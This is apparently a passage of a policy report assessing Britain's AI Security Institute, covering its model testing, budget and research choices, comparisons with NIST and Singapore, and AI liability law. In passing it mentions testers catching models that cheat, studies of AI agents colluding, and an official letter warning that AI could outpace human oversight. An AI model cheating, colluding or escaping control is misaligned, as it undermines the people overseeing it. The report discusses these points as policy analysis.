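The work was also slower than the six days suggest. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the institute had early access, so its testers may well have started before the announcement, and they had been developing their cyber tests since 2023. But the defence rests on this earlier work. A government that had started hiring on 7 April would have needed months to build a 32-step network, whereas Britain already had one, with scores from older models for comparison.

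The assessment's contribution is less clear. Anthropic had already said that the model was dangerous, so the British testers confirmed the danger and described its limits rather than discovering it. Their work is very useful when the only other account comes from the company selling the model, but it doesn't show that the institute would catch a danger that a developer had missed or hidden.

The advice that followed was mostly about basic security measures: installing updates, controlling access and keeping proper logs. The institute pointed readers to Cyber Essentials, a government scheme from 2014. This advice is sensible for any organisation with a weak network. The institute could have given it without testing Mythos, though the test may have made people more likely to follow it.

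Such tests also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies ability almost threefold and the second almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster estimate, and a newer version of Mythos completed every attack simulation the institute had. So testing gave the institute an early lead in knowledge, but it has to keep updating its tests to maintain that lead.

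### How much of the skill would carry over?

The remaining premise is that any later regulator will be able to use testers' skills. Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, who then led the institute, wrote in November 2024 that evaluations give governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when, and how to intervene", as quoted by TIME. At the time, the institute was working on capability thresholds that could trigger stricter rules.

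This argument is persuasive for rules about dangerous capabilities. If Parliament passes the October clause, somebody will have to do the testing, and it would be odd to train a second team from scratch. Even the Ada Lovelace Institute now credits the government's institute with world-class skill.

Testing built less of the capacity needed for other rules. The institute knows most about hacking, chemistry and biology. Some of its staff's skills would be useful in almost any regulator, such as building a sealed-off environment, noticing when a model has cheated, and working out how much a result might be due to chance. But staff don't learn how people use a product from years of testing models on anthrax, and Hogarth himself wrote in May 2024 that many of AI's risks would come from its deployment in a given context and not from the model.

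The early taskforce looked broader. Its first partners included the Collective Intelligence Project, which was to help develop tests of social effects. Heidy Khlaaf, who is now at AI Now and one of the institute's sharpest critics, was to lead the cyber security work of another partner, the firm Trail of Bits. The institute never entirely dropped social questions. In 2025 it published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, on how AI persuades people.

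The institute's change of name from "safety" to "security" in February 2025 seemed to confirm a narrower purpose. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", because "safety" covers accidents and general harm while "security" suggests an attacker. But according to DOsinga's *The world this wiki*, a digest of The Economist's coverage compiled by a language model, the changes were largely cosmetic. The institute removed references to "societal impacts" from its website at America's urging, but its core focus had always been security. If so, whoever chose the institute's first tests narrowed its purpose, rather than ministers in 2025.

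### How an early choice shapes later ones

Economists call this path dependence. An early choice makes the alternatives harder to adopt, so people keep to it even if they wouldn't choose it again.

A cyber test that has run since 2023 is valuable because testers can compare each new model with all the old ones. An institute with a spare million pounds in 2026 can run that test for another year and get a result that ministers will understand at once, or it can start a study of AI in job centres and perhaps have results in 2028. Choosing the cyber test is reasonable each time, but an institute that does so for several years will still know little about how AI is used in job centres, despite knowing a great deal about its use in hacking.

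Relationships with developers may have had a similar effect. TIME reported that after the failed request for model weights in 2023, British officials concluded that staying on good terms with the companies was far more important than antagonising them. Irving told the magazine that this kind of relationship is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". A body that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason not to campaign for a law that would compel them to cooperate, though there is no evidence that the institute has opposed one.

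Other governments also copied the model. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counted seven more institutes within two years, and a year later Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number at ten. Technology secretary Liz Kendall said the Mythos assessment had made many other countries extremely interested in learning from Britain, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). An industry has also grown up around testing, and people whose jobs depend on testing will usually want more of it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit British firms and think tanks that check AI systems with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year.

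The early choice need not be permanent. The EU founded a body that both tests and regulates. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the British institute, want it to focus less on testing models before release and more on helping private firms do so. Britain's lack of an AI law also has a simpler explanation than path dependence. The Sunak government thought premature regulation could damage innovation, a view repeated in Hogarth's own report, so it would probably have put off a law with or without an institute.

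### Who acts on a warning?

The defence is weakest on the ability to act, which is part of state capacity. The wiki entry *AI Security Institute* cites an Economist article headlined "Britain is the closest the world has to an AI safety inspector". A factory inspector can usually order a dangerous machine shut down, but the British institute can only report what it found, like the fire alarm without sprinklers in Ritchie's comparison.

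The comparison is a little more favourable to the institute than it sounds, because alarms save many lives in houses without sprinklers. Alarms work when the people who hear them can act, so the strength of the criticism depends on who receives the institute's warnings and what they can do about them.

Developers have acted on many of the institute's findings. In January 2025 TIME wrote that the institute had yet to prove that its tests could make AI safer. Later that year the institute found more than a dozen flaws in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and the company fixed all of them before release, according to CEPA. The CEPA article's writer was on a fellowship sponsored by Google, but OpenAI also reported the fixes, according to DOsinga. The fixes are evidence that testing can lead to changes, though they depended entirely on OpenAI's willingness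 to make them.

Security officials have also used the institute's knowledge. Beaumont wrote that in 2025 the institute ran several exercises and briefings for national security partners and other parts of government. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, discussed using such exercises in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. In October 2026 the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Cabinet Office jointly announced new defences in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*.

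Regulators that have used the findings are harder to find. None of the ten achievements Beaumont listed for 2025 concerns a British regulator, and the Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar complaint in 2026. If the skills were meant to prepare the state for regulation, this gap should worry defenders most.

Warnings don't always produce better defences within the government either. In November 2026, seven months after the Mythos assessment, a cyber-attack forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. He asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences only after the attack, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government's cyber security bill didn't cover its own services, and ministers have so far promised only to review whether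 it should. The investigation is continuing, so it isn't yet known whether heeding the April warning would have prevented the attack.

At the end of that month the institute's directors briefed the prime minister directly on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and they said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. These passages appear in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham had the letter published, read part of it to a parliamentary committee, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He also gave the institute the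 job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

In 2023 the department had one frontier AI researcher, so no prime minister could have received such a letter from his own staff. But while a hospital can update its computers after a warning about hacking, it can't do anything about AI that is starting to build its own successors. Only the developers or a government with power over them could respond to that, and within a week of the letter Burnham's business secretary had rejected a law requiring independent tests.

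## Did testing displace research on AI in use?

The critics' third premise is that testing crowded out other work. Research on AI in use is a good case for checking this, because an institute can study how people use chatbots without a new law. If its staff work on cyber ranges instead, they or their ministers chose to do so. Liability and competition law are a worse case, because no institute had the power to rewrite them.

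An institute with a fixed budget loses a month of other work for every month that someone spends on a hacking test, so in that sense testing crowded out research on AI in use. But critics also need to show that governments would have studied AI in use more if they had never taken up testing. A cancelled programme would be good evidence for that, as would a team that had to drop one subject for the other, or a similar country that skipped testing and did more research on AI in use.

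### Where the money went

UK AISI's main programme for research beyond the models themselves is its Systemic Safety Grants. Ministers promised up to £8.5 million for the grants at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the scheme opened that October with £4 million, enough for about 20 projects at up to £200,000 each. The institute announced 20 winners in April 2025, and its blog mentions no later round.

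The sums below cover different periods, so only the rough proportions mean much.

| Recipient or programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year | The institute's work as a whole |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, including outside money | Making AI systems behave as intended |
| Existing regulators | £10 million, promised in February 2024 | AI skills and tools |
| Systemic Safety Grants | £4 million at first, up to £8.5 million | AI's effects on society, beyond individual models |
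| Challenge Fund | £5 million | AI security and safety |

Even if the institute hands out the full £8.5 million, the systemic grants will come to about 13% of one year's budget. The £10 million meant to help regulators oversee AI in places such as banks and hospitals would fund the institute for about eight weeks. When the institute launched the Challenge Fund after changing its name, a government press release tied the fund to the institute's "renewed security focus".

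OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to one of these programmes, the Alignment Project, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026). OpenAI alone gave more to this research on models than the government first put into the systemic grants, whose partners were two public research funders. Developers can tilt an institute's work by funding it in this way, but adding money to one programme doesn't take it away from another.

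Not all of the systemic grants go to studies of AI in use. The AI Security Institute funded a project on AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents, which fits that description well, but it also funded a laboratory study of whether AI agents in game environments learn to compete or collude.

None of this shows that testing displaced research on use, because the money might not otherwise have gone to AI at all. If ministers had decided against testing in 2023, they could have spent the taskforce's first £100 million on computer chips or road repairs. To show displacement, a critic would have to find a plan for research on use that lost out to testing. The small share of the institute's budget that goes to such research doesn't show that there was one.

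Testing may even have helped research on AI in use, since the systemic grants might never have existed without an institute set up to test models. In the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, officials acknowledged that the institute had so far concentrated on how models themselves could be misused or cause accidental harm. They offered the grants to fund research on the systems and infrastructure around the models.

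### What the institute published

UK AISI listed 97 blog posts between February 2024 and October 2026. The table groups them by subject, based on each post's title and one-line summary. The first row covers posts about what models can do, how well safeguards hold, or how to run tests. Posts mainly about what people do with AI or how it affects them count as use. Posts about partnerships, staff, grants and international meetings count as organisation.

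| Subject | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|
| Models, safeguards and testing tools | 70 | 66 |
| Use and social effects | 6 | 12 |
| Law or markets | 0 | 0 |
| Organisation | 21 | 19 |

The generous count also includes posts on whether AI systems say they are AI, chatbots that flatter users, future crime, and AI-generated images of child abuse, and two announcements about the systemic grants. Excluding posts about organisation, studies of use make up 8% of posts on the strict count and 15% on the generous one.

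Counting titles gives the institute's very large study of persuasion in *Science* the same weight as a post introducing a piece of software. One could also argue that the persuasion study belongs in the first row, since it measured what models can do to people in an experiment. The UK government also publishes some research on AI in use that isn't on the institute's list, such as an assessment of AI's effects on the labour market.

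If testing had gradually displaced research on AI in use, the share of posts about that research should have fallen over time. On the strict count, one of the 25 posts published before the institute changed its name in February 2025 was about use, compared with five of the 72 published after, though none of the 30 most recent posts qualifies. Reclassifying one or two posts would change the trend. The list is therefore decent evidence that the institute did little research on use, but almost no evidence that it once did more.

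### Three studies of AI in use

The institute's studies of AI in use are few but good. One of them, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), examined 177,436 tools that let AI agents do things such as search the web, edit files or send money. Programmers had published the tools openly between November 2024 and February 2026, and all of them used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein used AI to sort the tools by whether they read information, analyse it or act on the world. He also matched each tool to an occupation in an American government database to estimate roughly how much a mistake would matter.

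Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. More worryingly, tools for taking action rose from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months. Most of them support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Stein tracked these as part of a trial with Britain's financial authorities, so this is one of the few cases where the institute's research is clearly connected to regulators.

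"Use" here means downloads, which Stein could count for only about a quarter of the tools. A download doesn't show whether an agent ever called the tool, or how that affected anyone. Still, the study needed no developer's permission. An institute can use public records to learn quite a lot about how AI spreads, without worrying about its access to the next model.

The second study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), began with a survey of 2,499 eligible British voters just after the July 2024 general election. About a third of the chatbot users, or 13% of the whole sample, had used a chatbot to look up politics or current affairs before the vote. In response to another question, 9% named chatbots as a source of political information over the previous four weeks.

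The team then ran experiments with 2,858 other people. In the main experiment, participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They researched two of the subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine, then rated the statements again. Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and the chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

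Luettgau and colleagues concluded that chatbots and search engines worked equally well, which is slightly stronger than their results support. They had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.05 in either direction would be negligible. But the 95% range for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could be somewhat worse or somewhat better than search engines. For comparison, the effect of doing research at all was 0.26. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* also warned that the study covered one country, one election and short sessions with a handful of models.

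The result is good news for developers, and one of the nine authors worked at Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude was used in the experiment. These facts don't justify rejecting the finding, but they are a reason to doubt that studies of use would be systematically less favourable to developers than tests of models. The institute's harshest published findings about developers' products came from its tests.

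In the third study, *AI and the future of work*, AISI gave 500 people one of four workplace tasks, such as monitoring a process or planning a project. It randomly assigned some of them access to a leading language model from early 2025. Those with access scored 25% higher on average than those without, but the two groups showed no statistically significant difference in how long they took. The benefit varied by task, and the model made no measurable difference on the planning task, which called for open-ended proposals.

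The institute called these results preliminary, and they come from people recruited online to do invented tasks. AI may help less in real jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the usual gain in productivity at 20–60% in controlled studies, but 15–30% in most experiments in actual workplaces. A government that relied only on controlled studies might expect too much from AI, much as one that tested only models might misjudge the products built on them.

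Two of the three studies therefore rely largely on experiments outside the places where people use AI. No title on the institute's list describes a study of how officials use an AI system in their own offices, which the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for in 2024.

A defender could answer, much as Clark did in 2023, that universities can do this research just as well. That is probably right for election surveys. LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) describes an academic survey of more than 2,000 British adults that found growing use of AI for political information. Universities can't easily get unreleased models, so it makes sense for the state to concentrate on those.

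The argument is much weaker for AI in public services. If a ministry gives its staff an AI system to summarise benefit claims, the government controls the building and the records, and decides who may observe the work. The institute could use this access, which universities lack, without asking a developer for anything unusual.

### What the change of name removed

When the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave Parliament a written statement titled *AI Security Institute*. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as its concerns, and said its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He also announced a team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office.

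Kyle presented this as what the institute had always done. That is mostly true of its published work, but not of its original remit, since the founding document promised tests for discrimination. The change was narrower than some critics feared, as the AI Security Institute still lists AI's influence on people's views and the resilience of society among its research areas.

Dropping bias is weak evidence that testing displaced research on use, because testers can look for bias in a model, as NIST did in its face recognition tests. Ministers removed a subject, and they could just as easily have removed it from an institute that only studied AI in use, for example by interviewing job applicants. Kyle said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that a system works as promised. If those programmes are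 effective, moving the subject may not have reduced the government's total effort.

### The same tilt in companies and universities

If the institutes caused the neglect of AI in use, it should be worst where the institutes are. But companies show the same tilt.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dating from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them by subject. Company research increasingly focused on work done before release, especially testing models and making them behave as intended. Universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias.

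The team also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found 67 company papers (about 4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (about 6% of the universities' output). Only six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with how AI influences people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

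The percentages are less worrying than they seem because they are shares of all papers on generative AI, most of which aren't about safety. Even if researchers cared a great deal about medical risks, the figure for those risks would be low. The search is also crude. It can count a finance paper that doesn't study a product in use, and miss a good study of teachers using chatbots because it contains none of the search terms.

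The small difference between the two groups matters more here than either percentage. Universities published a slightly larger share of papers on risky uses than companies did, and AI safety institutes direct neither group. The earliest papers also appeared almost four years before the first institute opened. Something other than the institutes must therefore explain much of the pattern.

Strauss and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that companies have little reason to publish evidence that their products harm customers when that evidence could be used in a lawsuit. The other is the influence of people who worry mainly about catastrophe and tend to see the model itself as the source of danger. Both could also have affected the institutes, the second directly through the researchers they hired.

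Limited access to data is a simpler explanation. Companies hold the records of what people type into their products and what the products reply, and outsiders see few of them. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving approved researchers protected access to these records, with deeper access for auditors and some legal protection for companies that take part. If an institute asked for usage records as insistently as UK AISI has asked for unreleased models, it could make this research much easier for itself and universities.

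*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published after release, nearly all by outsiders. The researchers scored each from 0 to 3 for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models.

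Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The method exaggerates this gap somewhat, because the team found outside papers by searching for the seven subjects but counted developers' reports whether or not they mentioned those subjects. The changes over time are more informative. Developers' average score for environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Their reporting on bias also declined, though less steadily, and recovered in the last quarter studied.

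Environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, just as Britain was preparing to open its institute. Critics of the institutes could cite that timing, but the interviewees gave other explanations. One said that companies played down bias because of the political climate. Another called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Part of the answer may be that, as one developer said, evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulation.

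Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluation reports involving UK AISI because these covered subjects such as biosecurity. Those subjects fit the picture of an institute that does little on social effects. But Reuel and colleagues' own study also looks at models apart from any particular product. Bias, privacy and energy use can all be measured without involving users, so even people who care a lot about AI's social effects often start with the model, which is easier to study.

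The institutes can still be faulted for neglecting research on AI in use, even though others neglected it too. Public money is most useful for studying what companies have a reason to avoid, and an institute that copies the companies' priorities loses some of that benefit. But this is a criticism of how governments chose to spend the money, and it would hold even if testing had displaced no other research.

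### Governments that tested products in use

Two governments did choose differently, at least in part. In June 2024 NIST, which houses the American institute, published a draft plan for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that studies people and AI systems together (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*). Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

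NIST examined the applications in three ways. It sent them fixed questions, had people try to break their safeguards, and had ordinary users talk to them for as long as they liked. NIST calls this last method field testing. The users tried to learn about a television series without spoilers, plan a meal around dietary restrictions, or plan a trip. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire, and experts assessed the conversations.

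NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. The maximum score is 10, and higher scores mean more risk. Each application had a different task, so it only makes sense to compare scores within a row.

| Task | Fixed questions | Attempts to break safeguards | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Avoiding television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
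| Planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The fixed questions made the first two applications look safer than they did with ordinary users, and the third, the meal planner, look much more dangerous. The field scores also include the users' own opinions, but comparing only the experts' assessments shows the same pattern. One possible reason for the meal planner's bad result is that its eight fixed questions were awkward and asked for more than most people do when planning dinner. They asked for the same barbecue on a budget, without nuts, for someone with coeliac disease, and then "the more raw, the better".

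The three applications show that fixed questions can mislead in either direction, though three are too few to show how often this happens. Studying products in use might therefore sometimes clear a product that had failed a model test.

ARIA's field tests still fell short of studying real-world use, because NIST asked users how likely they were to cook the suggested meal but didn't check whether anyone cooked it or fell ill. The pilot covered seven applications and took about 17 months from draft plan to report. UK AISI tested more than twice that number of models in little more than a year after it opened. This gives some support to defenders who say that testing models was quicker, although testing a model isn't really comparable to testing an application.

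Mark Przybocki, who leads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, told GovCIO Media & Research that human testers can reveal previously unknown effects (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). ARIA has continued. In August 2026, according to UMBC (2026), NIST asked for comments on a draft method for designing tests around an AI system's real-world risks. In September it published a planning manual for evaluations similar to ARIA's. So NIST took on model testing and also kept developing an alternative to it, at a time when its AI institute was short of money and leaders.

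Singapore's testing came closer to actual use. In February 2025 its AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by the government's media and technology regulator, began pairing organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. Under the rules in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the application had to be live or about to go live, an outside organisation had to test it, and testing the underlying model alone was not enough. The foundation published 17 case studies. It described the existing work on model safety as "necessary, but not sufficient", because a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an office helpdesk.

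According to Singapore's economic development agency, the EDB, human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This makes such testing harder to scale up than a set of automated questions. It was still technical testing of applications, not research on the people who use them.

Singapore kept testing models when it started this pilot. Its regulator, IMDA, announced the pilot together with a report on language model tests it had run with Japan through the international network of institutes. Singapore has a much smaller population than Britain and still started both, so testing models doesn't have to displace the study of products. That weakens the claim that testing crowded out this work, but it also makes Britain's neglect of it harder to excuse. UK AISI had the money and staff for a similar pilot, and it could have begun with the government's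 own software.

ARIA and the Singapore pilot both tested applications that organisations had volunteered, so a company with something to hide could stay away. ARIA's organisers told AFCEA, a defence technology association, that it was a research programme and was not designed for oversight or certification. The Singapore pilot's stated aims were to help businesses adopt AI and to build a market for testing firms. Testing products instead of models would change what governments learn, but companies would still decide whether to take part. A law that only gave testers access to unreleased models wouldn't fix that, because the evidence about use is in the records of the companies, hospitals and ministries that run the products.

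## Did testing take the place of liability?

An institute can decide to study AI in use, but it can't make a developer pay compensation. Courts and legislatures do that, sometimes on the advice of law commissions. If testing took the place of liability, judges or legislators must have delayed, weakened or dropped rules on compensation because an official test seemed an adequate substitute.

Few people, if any, seem to have made this claim about a safety institute in particular. The usually cited work from the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now does not make it. Californian consumer lawyers and campaigners expressed the worry most clearly in 2025, when they opposed a plan to let private certifiers protect AI companies from lawsuits. Their reasoning would apply equally to a government tester whose results had the same legal effect.

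### How an injured person wins compensation

Suppose a pharmacy's website has a chatbot built on a large developer's model. A customer asks whether she can take two medicines together, the chatbot wrongly says yes, and the combination damages her liver.

To win a negligence claim, she would have to prove that the pharmacy or the developer owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss the law recognises, such as an injury or lost wages. She couldn't prove causation if her doctor had already given her the same bad advice and she would have followed it anyway.

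The claimant can easily establish that the pharmacy owed her a duty of care, but it is less certain that the developer did, because she never dealt with the developer and it may not have known that a pharmacy was using its model. Breach by the developer is hard to prove because the developer holds most of the evidence about how it trained and tested the model.

Under strict liability, an injured person wouldn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. The company would then have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. British and EU law already impose strict liability for defective products, although it isn't clear whether software on its own counts as a product under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987.

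Liability compensates people who have been hurt, and the threat of it makes companies take care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Testing may also help prevent harm, since a developer that hears about a flaw can fix it, but however well UK AISI does its job, testing can't compensate an injured customer for the cost of her treatment.

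### What an official test does to a claim

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, ruling on a case about a barge that had broken loose while nobody was aboard, offered a rule of thumb for deciding whether someone has breached a duty of care. Someone should take a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L.

Suppose a developer could spend £2 million on a safeguard that stops its model from helping to attack hospital networks. A successful attack would cost £500 million, and the developer reasonably estimates the chance of one at 0.1%. The expected loss is £0.5 million, so leaving out the safeguard isn't negligent. Then a government institute tests the model, which breaks into a simulated hospital network. If that raises a reasonable estimate of the chance to 1%, the expected loss becomes £5 million and leaving out the safeguard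 would be negligent.

| Situation | Expected loss prevented | Is a £2 million safeguard due? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test, P = 0.1% | £0.5 million | No |
| Break-even point, P = 0.4% | £2 million | Only if P is any higher |
| After the test, P = 1% | £5 million | Yes |
| After the test, but the safeguard stops only a third of attacks | £1.67 million | No |

The last row shows that a bad result is not enough for the claimant. She also has to point to something the developer should have done whose benefits would have justified its cost.

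No court will know P this precisely, and judges rarely do the calculation, but the example shows how a test can help a claimant. Once the developer has a warning from a government laboratory in its files, it will find it harder to argue that nobody would have foreseen the attack. The warning would help the claimant even under strict liability. British law lets a producer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence would fail if an official tester had already discovered it. And since UK AISI tests models at no charge, a developer that turned down a test would probably struggle to explain why it hadn't known about the defect.

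A test can also hurt the claimant's case. The developer could tell the court that it let a government institute examine the model, that the testers found nothing serious, and that careful developers do the same. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in 1932, after a tug company lost barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but Hand ruled against the company because a whole industry can be careless. Following common practice is therefore evidence of care, but it isn't conclusive.

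Another reason a clean result should carry little weight is that, as Barnett and Thiergart pointed out, the testers' failure to get something dangerous out of a model doesn't show that nobody else can. A judge or jury may not appreciate this, but the claimant's lawyer could quote UK AISI's own statements that its tests are not certificates.

Companies might therefore see an institute as a source of evidence against them as well as reassurance. Ritchie expected that this fear could make them less willing to cooperate. If he is right, testing works badly as a substitute for liability unless the law protects companies that agree to be tested.

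### What California considered

California Governor Gavin Newsom cited the US AI Safety Institute when he vetoed a new legal duty for AI developers in September 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safeguards against critical harm and let the state attorney general sue those that didn't. In his veto message, Newsom mentioned that the institute was developing guidance on national security risks.

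This is the best evidence that an institute's existence made it easier to reject such a duty, but it isn't strong. Newsom mentioned the institute only briefly. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, which is similar to the critics' objection to testing models. He would probably have vetoed the bill even without the institute.

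SB 813 came closer to an outright trade. Under its March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers. If a model or application was certified at the time of the harm, that would have been a defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except a claim of intentional misconduct. Certifiers would have needed plans to deal with cyber-attacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and models that act on their own. These are largely the risks the institutes test for. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

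To illustrate their objections, the committee's analysts described a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, her family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. The analysts also thought that companies would avoid looking for dangers in certified systems, because a company that knew about a danger might appear to have caused the harm on purpose. They added that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards.

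Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of lawyers who represent injured people, argued that the shield was unnecessary because courts could already consider whether a company had met a good standard, and that the bill added protection for companies that had met a bad one.

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill despite its liability shield. TechNet complained that industry might have too little influence over the certifiers. The groups may have hoped for better terms, but their opposition is still some evidence against the theory that companies favour testing mainly because it could protect them from lawsuits.

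By the time of the committee's hearing in April 2025, the bill's author had agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a claimant could overcome with evidence. The final text dropped the presumption as well. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill became law on 9 September 2026, and an audit under its standards is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim for harm. These audits are voluntary. The law is now roughly what Consumer Attorneys said it was before the bill.

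Legislators were offered the exchange that critics fear, testing in place of liability, and they refused it. But the offer was serious, and they might have accepted it if lawyers for injured people had been less organised.

### Federal bills

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that developers get relief from state AI laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. Federal legislators have since drafted several bills that combine testing with pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

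Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would put CAISI into law, move it out of NIST and give it $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. CAISI would license private auditors to examine developers' precautions. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

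Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but thought its pre-emption made it harmful overall. The draft exempts laws that apply generally from pre-emption, including ordinary negligence law, so the pharmacy's customer could probably still sue. A state law creating special liability for developers that test their models carelessly before release would be much more vulnerable to pre-emption, because the draft defines development to include that testing. Bullock also warned that no earlier pre-emption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it.

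The sponsors narrowed the pre-emption in July, when they introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the bill now pre-empts state law only on the catastrophic risks the federal rules would cover, and that states keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the earlier draft, now supports the bill.

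The immunity in the FRONTIER Act would protect auditors rather than developers. If a model caused a catastrophe after a licensed auditor had assessed it, the victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious physical injury caused by the auditor's wilful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil claim. An auditor that had followed the bill's requirements and the government's rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

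Victims could still sue the developer, so the bill doesn't let testing replace the developer's liability, but it does weaken a check on the testing. Bullock feared that auditors paid by developers would compete to cause them the least trouble. Illinois lacks a strong system for overseeing auditors, and he thought that only the uncertain prospect of lawsuits would discourage a developer there from hiring a lenient one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a careless auditor would have little to fear from the people its mistakes injured, so the government would have to keep auditors honest through licensing.

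The bill would also exempt audit reports given to the government from freedom of information requests. An injured person's lawyer could obtain them only from the developer, through the court, after a lawsuit has begun.

Senate negotiators want a duty of care that would oblige developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, along with a government power to block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, also wants developers to work with government experts on testing, which would introduce testing and a duty of care together. But the draft would override state AI laws, and since the negotiators had published no text by mid-September, it wasn't clear whether an injured person could sue under the new duty or only the government could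 enforce it.

Some legislators have addressed liability and catastrophic risk at the same time. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat proposed a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers on the same day that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a plan for catastrophic risks.

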